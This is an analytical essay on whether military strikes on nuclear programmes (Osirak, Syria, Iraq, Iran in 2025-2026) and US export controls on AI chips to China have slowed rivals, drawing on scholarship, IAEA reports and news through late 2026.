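Bombing can destroy a nuclear plant and kill the people who run it, but the surviving engineers keep their knowledge. An attack may also make the government want nuclear weapons more. The result therefore depends partly on how long the damage takes to repair and partly on what the government decides afterwards.

These two effects can work against each other. Suppose a government could build a bomb in five years, and there is a 30% chance that it will try. An attack extends the work from five years to eight but raises the chance of an attempt to 60%. Six years later, the attack looks like a success, because the government cannot have a bomb yet, whereas without the attack there would have been a 30% chance that it had one. Ten years after the attack, the chance that it has a bomb is 60% instead of 30%. The attacker could strike again within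 the eight years, but only if it can find the new sites.

### Israel's attack on Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor that France had supplied and the IAEA inspected. Iranian jets had attacked it the previous September but did only minor damage. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that without the raid Saddam Hussein would have made "three, four, five bombs", and many people still cite it as proof that force works.

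The political scientist Dan Reiter (2005) argued in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb and may have hastened it. French technicians and IAEA inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt to make plutonium for weapons in the reactor. After the raid, Iraq put far more money and people into a secret programme.

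Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) used new Iraqi sources and reached a more mixed verdict. The raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but it also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The programme was very inefficient, yet Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work. Her policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), says that Iraq had wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a bigger reactor without inspectors.

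Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer agree that the raid made Iraq more determined, but they differ over the delay, for which Reiter gives Israel little credit. Braut-Hegghammer's account damages Israel's case more in one respect, since it implies that there was no weapons programme to delay. But a government that was collecting the know-how might have started one later anyway. If so, the raid led Saddam to decide sooner but made his decision harder to carry out. Nobody can say which effect would have mattered more, because the war that followed Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait ended the programme first.

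### What the statistical studies found

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2009) examined every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, to find out what leads states to attack. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

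If condemnation deters few attackers, as that result suggests, the precedent set by American strikes may weaken the taboo without leading to many more attacks. But the study covers states that already felt gravely threatened, and a precedent might matter more to states that feel less threatened. Governments do sometimes cite condemnation as a reason not to attack. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that it was one reason India did not bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, and one reason George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor.

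Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 to judge whether each had delayed the target country's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused some delay, but the effect was "rather modest". Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed the facilities or did not know where the facilities were.

Few attacks have targeted nuclear programmes, and the count depends on which attacks are included. Braut-Hegghammer finds arguably only three aimed specifically at a nuclear programme: the Allied operations against a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, the attack on Osirak, and the 2007 attack in Syria. In a later article, Fuhrmann and Kreps count two peacetime strikes since 1941, both Israeli. With so few cases, a new reading of one could change a finding about peacetime attacks, as Osirak shows.

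Syria is the best case for force. An Israeli raid heavily damaged a Syrian reactor before it started operating, and Syria bulldozed the remains. Few leaders protested. Syria had relied on North Korean help and had no other site of comparable importance. It never tried again, but the civil war that broke out in 2011 may be part of the reason.

A fair test would also compare these countries with ones that escaped attack. The United States considered bombing China's programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, and India planned a raid on Pakistan's but called it off at the last minute. All three countries later tested nuclear weapons. South Africa, which the Soviet Union considered attacking in the 1970s, built bombs and then dismantled them. Advocates of force can reasonably cite the first three cases as support. However, governments probably held back partly because an attack would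 have been difficult or risked a major war, so we cannot tell from these cases what bombing would have achieved.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks which delayed a programme came well before the danger was imminent, when international law gives them the least support. Braut-Hegghammer similarly expects attacks to do most good against countries with very little nuclear infrastructure, for which rebuilding may be too expensive. A country that can already enrich uranium needs less time to recover and has powerful people with an interest in recovering. Using Iran as her example, she warned that if such a country's leaders have not agreed to build a bomb, an attack might persuade them to do so.

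### Iraq between two wars

In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities. According to Fuhrmann, many of the bombs missed, and some plants survived because American planners did not know they existed. After the war, the Security Council required Iraq to let inspectors find and dismantle what remained. Military force made these inspections possible, but the inspectors found much more than the bombs had hit and did most of the dismantling.

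American cruise missiles hit an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993, partly to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors, and significantly curtailed one of the country's enrichment methods. American and British aircraft attacked again in December 1998, but only one of the targets they hit seems to have been connected to the nuclear programme. The inspectors left just before the 1998 attack and did not return for four years, during which outsiders had to guess what Iraq was doing.

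American officials wrongly believed that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. After inspectors returned in November 2002, the IAEA carried out more than 200 inspections in just over three months. On 7 March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived programme. Documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were fakes. A separate UN team, led by Hans Blix, had found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq was destroying them under supervision. Blix asked for some months to finish the team's work. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

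The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to search the country after the invasion, largely confirmed what the inspectors had reported. Its final report (2004) found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also found that Saddam wanted to be able to resume weapons programmes once sanctions ended. The war therefore had no existing nuclear programme to destroy, though its supporters can say that it removed this longer-term danger. It killed more than 100,000 civilians.

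Supporters of the invasion of Iraq also point to Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003. The invasion may have frightened its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. But Libya had been seeking better relations with Washington for years, and the United States and its partners had just intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way there. The war was probably one influence among several.

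### The 2015 deal with Iran and the American exit

Centrifuges enrich uranium by separating out the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons need about 90%. Iran's July 2015 deal with the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain, Germany and the EU barred it from enriching uranium above 3.67%. The deal also limited its stockpile of this uranium to about 200 kg, a limit that would have lasted until 2031.

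To comply, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage. Inspectors could visit its declared sites daily, request access to others and monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. American officials estimated that Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return, Iran got relief from sanctions.

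President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then broke them in stages. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. It also ended the additional inspections the deal had provided for.

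The order of events suggests that the American exit from the nuclear deal was a major cause of the enrichment that followed, though probably not the only one. Iran took its largest steps after Americans had elected Joe Biden, who wanted to revive the deal, and after an attack killed its leading nuclear scientist. Sabotage and assassination, which are also uses of force, may have helped push Iran towards 60% enrichment. Its government could also have stopped at a lower level, since none of its power stations needed uranium enriched to 60%.

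By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, that is enough for ten nuclear weapons by an IAEA yardstick, if Iran enriched it further. This stockpile had brought Iran much closer to a bomb, but American intelligence agencies had told Congress that March that Iran was not building one.

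The inspectors' knowledge was already incomplete. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) notes that the IAEA admitted in May 2025 that it no longer had "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's nuclear programme, meaning an unbroken record from visits, cameras and seals. But its inspectors were still visiting Iranian facilities almost every day and could check the declared uranium.

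### From the strikes of June 2025 to the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations, because for years it had failed to explain uranium traces at sites it had never declared. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, and the inspectors have never seen the plant. The United States joined Israel on 22 June and attacked three nuclear sites. Israel also killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists.

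Three days later, the White House published a statement titled *Iran's Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025). The IAEA had stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and at the end of June it withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* explains that the law let a national security council refuse inspections until it was satisfied about Iran's security.

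Inspectors regained some access that autumn. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to director general Rafael Grossi's statement to the agency's board that month (IAEA, 2025), but they still could not enter the bombed ones.

European pressure then helped to end the Cairo agreement. In August, France, Germany and Britain had started a procedure to restore the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran said that it would suspend the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the same day that the IAEA's board passed another resolution, according to an IAEA report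 reproduced in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Inspectors therefore stayed out partly because of the bombing and partly because Iran was retaliating against measures that several governments had taken together through the UN and the IAEA.

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva in February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Grossi said on 2 March that he had no indication that nuclear facilities had been hit (IAEA, 2026), but AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that they were hit later. All field inspections stopped. When they resumed around the first week of June, inspectors could visit only Bushehr, an undamaged nuclear power station.

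The most intense fighting ended in April, though American air strikes resumed for a time in June. Later that month the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum of broad principles for ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But inspectors did not get into the bombed sites. The table shows how they have become able to see less of the programme.

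| Period | Iran's most highly enriched uranium | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to mid-2019 | 3.67%, about 200 kg at most | All declared sites and centrifuge workshops |
| April 2021 to June 2025 | 60%, rising to 440.9 kg | Declared sites, but no longer the workshops |
| Autumn 2025 to February 2026 | Unverified | Many undamaged sites |
| June to December 2026 | Unverified | Bushehr only |

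### The referral to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Niger voted against it, and eight abstained. The formal reason was an old finding of unexplained uranium traces, but the governments behind the resolution also wanted inspectors back in the bombed sites. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany argued that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances.

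The referral was unlikely to lead to new measures because Russia and China can veto them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, told AFP that it was "an exercise in futility". But 22 other governments sided with the United States in Vienna, even after it had bombed Iran twice. Disagreement over Iran also troubled that year's NPT conference.

Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. It points out that attacks followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months, and it suspects that the agency wants to see the damage so that Washington can judge how well its weapons worked. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that when the State Department offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, Iran warned that inspectors might spy for the reward.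 Grossi promised to protect confidential information.

This argument obviously serves Iran's interests, and Iran is still bound by its obligations under the NPT. But the fear behind the argument is understandable, because a government that tells inspectors where it has moved its uranium may be giving its enemies a target. Inspections are therefore difficult to combine with a continuing threat of force, even if the inspectors share nothing improperly. In Iraq after 1991, by contrast, the fighting had stopped and Iraq had accepted inspections as a condition of the ceasefire.

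### What Iran has lost

Grossi reported on 13 November 2026 that the IAEA still could not verify the 440.9 kg, or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all of its declared material in peaceful use, but it also did not find that Iran had diverted any.

The damage to Iran's enrichment plants supports the case that the attacks worked. The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. The institute saw no way for Iran to produce weapons-grade uranium at those plants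 after the strikes.

Iran does not seem to have repaired the damaged facilities either. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the IAEA had identified no activity to repair or rebuild any of them since June 2025 (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). This is a better record than many sceptics expected. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) predicted that Iran could rebuild "in relatively short order" because it had its own experts and depended little on foreign suppliers. They also thought Iran had scattered its programme too widely for an attack to achieve much.

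However, Grossi's observation covers only the damaged facilities, and his inspectors cannot enter them. Satellite images would probably show new roofs and cranes there, but they may not show work underground or at other sites. Iraq, for example, never rebuilt its Osirak reactor, so satellite images of the ruins throughout the 1980s would have shown no repairs while a much more serious programme grew elsewhere.

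### What nobody can see

There is some ambiguous evidence of other sites in Iran. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Hindustan Times' *Construction of new underground facility underway near Iran's Isfahan, satellite images show* reports that Iran has been building an underground complex at Behjatabad unusually quickly since December 2025. The institute that estimated the centrifuge losses thinks the complex could be for missiles but cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. At Pickaxe Mountain, another underground site, the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw signs of work inside but judged that Iran could not yet enrich uranium there.

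The uranium may not have moved. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that it remained near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg, a little under half the stock, is still at one site. By the agency's measure, that is enough for at least four weapons. If rubble has sealed the uranium in, Iran may struggle to reach it without being detected by American satellites, but inspectors would also find it hard to reach.

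The location of the uranium probably matters more than the number of centrifuges Iran lost. Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes most of the work needed to make it weapons-grade, so a hidden plant with far fewer centrifuges than Iran lost could enrich it the rest of the way. Iran might have enough centrifuges for this, since inspectors lost track of its production of them years before the strikes. It would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon, and the loss of scientists and laboratories must have made that harder.

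Both readings of the attacks may therefore be right. The attacks very probably ended Iran's ability to enrich uranium on a large scale for some years, but they also left nobody outside Iran able to count a uranium stock that inspectors had previously measured. An attacker who expects Iran to race for a bomb might accept that trade-off, but it looks much worse to someone who thinks Iran would have stayed just short of a bomb under inspection, as it had for four years.

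The 2015 deal removed most of Iran's enriched uranium from the country and let inspectors confirm that it had gone, whereas there is no public evidence that bombing destroyed any of the 440.9 kg. Bombing put centrifuges out of use more permanently, because the deal left the surplus ones in storage and Iran could use them again when the deal collapsed. Neither the deal nor the bombing settled what Iran's leaders wanted, and the attacks have since killed the leader who had the final say.

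### What would decide between the readings

Inspectors could answer the most urgent question by finding the uranium and weighing it. If they accounted for nearly all of the 440.9 kg and saw no sign that anyone had opened the containers since June 2025, the attacks would look much more successful than they do now. A large shortfall would make the attacks look less successful, unless Iran could show that the missing material was under rubble. Inspectors would also need to visit the new Isfahan plant and count the surviving centrifuges. Dust samples could reveal whether anyone had enriched uranium beyond 60%.

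It will be harder to find out whether the attacks strengthened the desire for a bomb. Iran's withdrawal from the NPT would be a bad sign, but it might also be a bargaining move. The clearest evidence would come from internal documents or people who worked in the programme. Braut-Hegghammer published her account of Iraq thirty years after the strike on Osirak, using sources that became available only after Saddam's government fell.

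The absence of an Iranian bomb in 2030 would be weak evidence that the strikes had worked, because American intelligence had found no decision to build one before the attacks. An Iranian test would not settle the matter either, since supporters of the strikes could say that it would have come sooner without them, and critics could say that it would never have come. A test within a few years would still count heavily against the strikes, because their main justification was to prevent one.

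In early December 2026, inspections did not look likely to happen soon. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of attacked or threatened facilities as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the attacks, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Another senior official said Iran would keep the Strait of Hormuz closed until Washington met seven conditions. These include lifting the American naval blockade and sanctions, according to Habertürk's *İran'dan Trump'ın "İran ile anlaşma arayışında değiliz" açıklamasına yanıt*. Trump said he was no longer looking for a deal.

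IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January* reports that Trump also put off any decision on further action until January. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said in November that economic pain made more military action unnecessary, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Economic pressure may limit what Iran can afford to rebuild, but it cannot reveal where the uranium is.

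## Whether one country can withhold a technology

Refusing to sell a technology to a rival is gentler than bombing its plants, but it also slows the rival only until it can replace what it has lost. A refused buyer can find another seller, smuggle the goods or learn to make them. When Britain banned exports of textile machinery in the eighteenth century, several prominent Americans tried to get around the ban, with encouragement from Alexander Hamilton (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). The United States now refuses to sell some technologies itself, most ambitiously the chips that companies use to train advanced AI models.

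### How an export control works

The Commerce Control List divides dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, into ten categories and gives each item a number, a description and a reason for controlling it. An exporter checks the number against the destination to see whether it needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Unlisted items may still need a licence if they are going to a weapons programme or to a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign firms and people whose activities it considers contrary to American security or foreign policy.

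BIS has nine days to decide on an application, ask for more information or refer the application to other departments. Those departments, usually State, Defense and Energy, then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and BIS treats silence as consent. Disputes go up through three committees and can end with the president. Everything before the president's decision should take no more than 90 days.

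A refused exporter can appeal on the ground of foreign availability by showing that buyers can get a product of comparable quality from a non-American source, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. Congress has told officials to consider this since 1969, when companies complained that they were losing sales to European and Japanese competitors. Officials sometimes answered that the American product was better, so refusing to export it still did some good. The companies replied that they won orders because their products were better, and that they would lose the market for good if they had to wait for competitors to catch up. Both sides were probably right, because this kind of control works until a competitor matches the American product.

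American export controls also apply abroad, which makes them harder to avoid. Foreign companies generally need an American licence to re-export a listed product if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of it. The foreign direct product rule can cover even goods with no American parts, if they were made with American technology, software or equipment. BIS expanded this rule in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. A Taiwanese manufacturer could then break American law by selling a Taiwanese chip to a Chinese customer. BIS extended its controls to more foreign-made goods in December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

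Anyone convicted of breaking these rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Catching violators abroad is difficult. In 2021 BIS had export control officers in only seven foreign countries, and it has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Punishment can also come late. Between 2015 and 2021 the American company Cadence sold chip design software to a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List. Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025, ten years after the sales began, and paid about $213 million in penalties, which may deter other companies.

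### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Sanctions can withhold much more than a single technology, including aid, trade and finance. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, thinks their main effect on nuclear proliferation is deterrence, which their seemingly poor record hides. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he compared countries around the world between 1950 and 2000, compiled a new set of cases in which the United States had used sanctions against proliferation, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. The late 1970s matter because that is when Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law and the United States began to carry it out regularly.

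Governments consider the risk of sanctions before they start pursuing a technology. A government that depends on American trade and protection has a lot to lose and usually decides against it. Those that go ahead tend to be isolated and have little to lose, so the United States imposes sanctions mostly on the countries least likely to give in.

Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States, and fear of sanctions stops all of them. The other five go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and one gives up. Counting only imposed sanctions would give a success rate of one in five, although sanctions or the fear of them stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

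One difficulty with Miller's argument is that countries dependent on the United States are often countries it protects, so they have less need of a bomb. Protection alone would not explain why behaviour changed in the late 1970s, since most of the alliances were much older. But American law was not the only thing that changed in that decade, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed and the NPT was gaining members. Reviewers of Miller's later book mostly accepted his case. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions since the mid-1970s convincing.

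Nuclear energy can also create dependence. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, partly because the programmes attract monitoring and partly because they make a state more vulnerable to sanctions. This is evidence against the complaint Trager recorded that sharing peaceful nuclear technology spreads the bomb.

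The threat of sanctions deters a government only if it can expect to avoid them by complying. Miller (2019) recommended that the United States provide prompt and meaningful sanctions relief after a deal, and put nonproliferation ahead of its other disputes with the country. The United States had done the opposite in 2018, when it left the Iran nuclear deal partly over other disputes.

Miller's theory rests on dependence on the United States, so it implies that one country's sanctions can be enough when the target relies on that country. American sanctions are much weaker against North Korea, which has hardly any American trade to lose and a long border with China. Comparing the success rates of unilateral and multilateral sanctions would be misleading, because governments may recruit partners mainly for stubborn targets. Joint sanctions could then have the worse record even though every partner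 added pressure.

Miller's findings also have little bearing on chip controls on China. A government that fears nuclear sanctions can avoid them by not building a bomb. Washington has not offered China any comparable choice about AI, so the controls can only slow China down, and their success depends on how well they keep the chips out.

### The controls on AI chips

Few technologies should be easier to withhold than advanced chips. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, only the United States and a few democratic allies produce these chips and many of the inputs needed to make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. Factories in Taiwan make them, using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

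Before 2018, American companies sold China a wide range of chips and chipmaking tools. The first Trump administration restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, above all Huawei. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration added controls on the sale of certain technologies to the whole country. The new rule covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

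Officials who control chip exports have to set a limit on how powerful a chip can be without a licence, and companies can then design one that falls just below it. Nvidia did this for China by reducing the speed at which its best chips exchanged data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later BIS responded by measuring a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its area. The table shows what happened next.

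| When | What Washington did | What Nvidia offered China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controlled the A100 and H100 | A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Controlled the A800 and H800 | H20, with fewer processing cores |
| Spring 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | A promise to modify the H20 further |
| August 2025 | Approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | H20 |
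| January 2026 | Agreed to consider H200 sales case by case | H200, on conditions |

Chipmaking tools needed a different approach, because American companies make only some of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and the Dutch government had already stopped it from selling them to China. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* judges that this should, in principle, prevent China from making the two most advanced generations of chips. But the October 2022 rule also restricted older kinds of tools that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell. The United States spent months persuading both governments to align their rules with its own. Japan's new controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September.

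Some foreign toolmakers used the American controls to win Chinese customers from American competitors, according to a November 2024 report on the site of The Republic of Agora. The report recommended that the United States limit further unilateral controls on tools and offer allies incentives to join shared controls.

### The Diffusion Rule and the H200

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to extend the chip controls to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule exempted the United States and 18 partners. Most other countries could buy chips up to a limit on total computing power, mainly through data centres that BIS had approved, while BIS would almost automatically refuse sales to China, Russia and North Korea. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed American models.

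The list of 18 partners left many NATO allies in the middle group, and governments and companies protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal most of it until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American officials had tried to ration a technology worldwide without first getting the countries whose supply they were limiting to agree.

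President Trump had meanwhile relaxed the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best at the time. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials had come to think limited sales could slow China's push to make its own chips. The January 2026 rule capped shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers. Each chip had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government collected a 25% tariff there.

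China then declined most of the chips. By May, Washington had allowed ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but they held back after guidance from their government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

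### Smuggling and rented computing

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how American prosecutors broke up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If the chips were worth $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, less than 1% of the number waiting in Hong Kong. But this case doesn't show how many chips got through in total, because prosecutors can count only the smugglers they catch.

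Knowing where the chips are would make smuggling harder. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking them was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. On 30 November 2026, under pressure from Congress, Nvidia announced that some foreign data centres would have to use its software to confirm which chips they held and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips.

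Chinese companies also used the chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. In October 2023, BIS had banned sales to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the ban did not expressly cover renting. BIS had advised companies that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations.

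It reversed this position in November 2026. A company now needs a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies also need a licence to send advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions.

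The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts in several unconnected places. That would be enough to run many models, but it would be hard to train a very large one this way. The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill.

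Gomes objects to access restrictions on broader grounds. He argues that, without a supervised alternative, restrictions push users from services that someone can partly audit to smugglers, offshore providers and other sources that nobody can audit. A Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia may move the work to a data centre in China that no American can inspect. Being able to see the work has some value, much as it did with Iran's uranium, but it reduces the danger only if somebody uses the information. Until late 2026, the United States did not require companies that rent out computing power to check what their Chinese customers were doing with it.

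### Chips made in China

Huawei's Ascend chips are still slower than Nvidia's, but Tom's Hardware reports that customers increasingly regard them as good enough for many uses. Chinese designers have also been replacing American technology wherever they can. Whitney (2024) concluded in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that the controls had accelerated and expanded these efforts.

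In 2014, four years before Washington began to tighten its controls, China set a national goal of leading the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030. Its refusal of the H200 also suggests that it sought self-sufficiency for more reasons than a lack of access to American chips, since otherwise its government should have welcomed the chance to buy them. But Beijing may have learned from 2022 that Washington could cut off the supply again, and it reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had to pass through the United States. The refusal shows that selling chips in 2026 did not undo China's push for domestic ones, but it is unclear whether the push would have been weaker without the controls.

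Some of China's progress came through gaps in the controls. BIS said in May 2025 that Huawei had violated the controls in developing its Ascend chips. Experts cited by the Congressional Research Service believe the chips came from factories that BIS knew about but had not put on the Entity List. Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's efforts to make high-bandwidth memory, was also not on the list as of September 2025 and could still buy American tools. AI chips need this memory, and some experts consider it China's worst bottleneck. Better enforcement might therefore have delayed China's domestic chips for longer, although BIS's slow process gave Chinese companies time to stockpile tools before new rules arrived.

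Christopher McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, told Congress in November 2025 that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were among the most powerful tools the United States had in its technological competition with China (McGuire 2025, *Export Control Loopholes*). Beijing has reportedly pressed Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory. This gives his claim some support, since Beijing would have little reason to do so if Chinese companies could already make enough.

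### What China's computing power and models can show

Gomes cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put the United States' share of the world's AI computing clusters in 2025, measured by performance, at roughly three-quarters and China's at about 15%. That ratio is five to one, but Abiri put it at about ten to one, so these estimates are rough. The shares also count clusters by location, so one in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents all of it.

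One would expect a gap this large if the controls worked, but American companies would probably have led without them, because they have spent heavily on data centres for commercial reasons. To measure the controls' effect, researchers would have to estimate how many chips Chinese companies would have bought if Washington had let them, including those they would have bought instead of Huawei's.

The lag between Chinese and American models is even harder to interpret, because chips last for years and a Chinese model from 2025 partly reflects what the rules allowed in 2023. According to Abiri's figures, the lag had almost disappeared on one popular ranking by February 2025. People often cite DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed, but DeepSeek used the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

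The lag between Chinese and American models is not enough to determine how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers. Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind. The controls have delayed them by six months if they would otherwise have been two months behind, but have had no effect on the lag if they would have been eight months behind anyway. The lag may also be short because Chinese developers can read published research and learn from the outputs of American models. In that case, a shortage of chips might have other effects, such as limiting how many people a company can serve or how many experiments its researchers can run at once.

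A more informative sign would be a lag that grew as older chips wore out and models needed more computing power. If the lag stayed short even after the November 2026 rule cut off rented computing, that would be much stronger evidence against the controls than anything DeepSeek achieved.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

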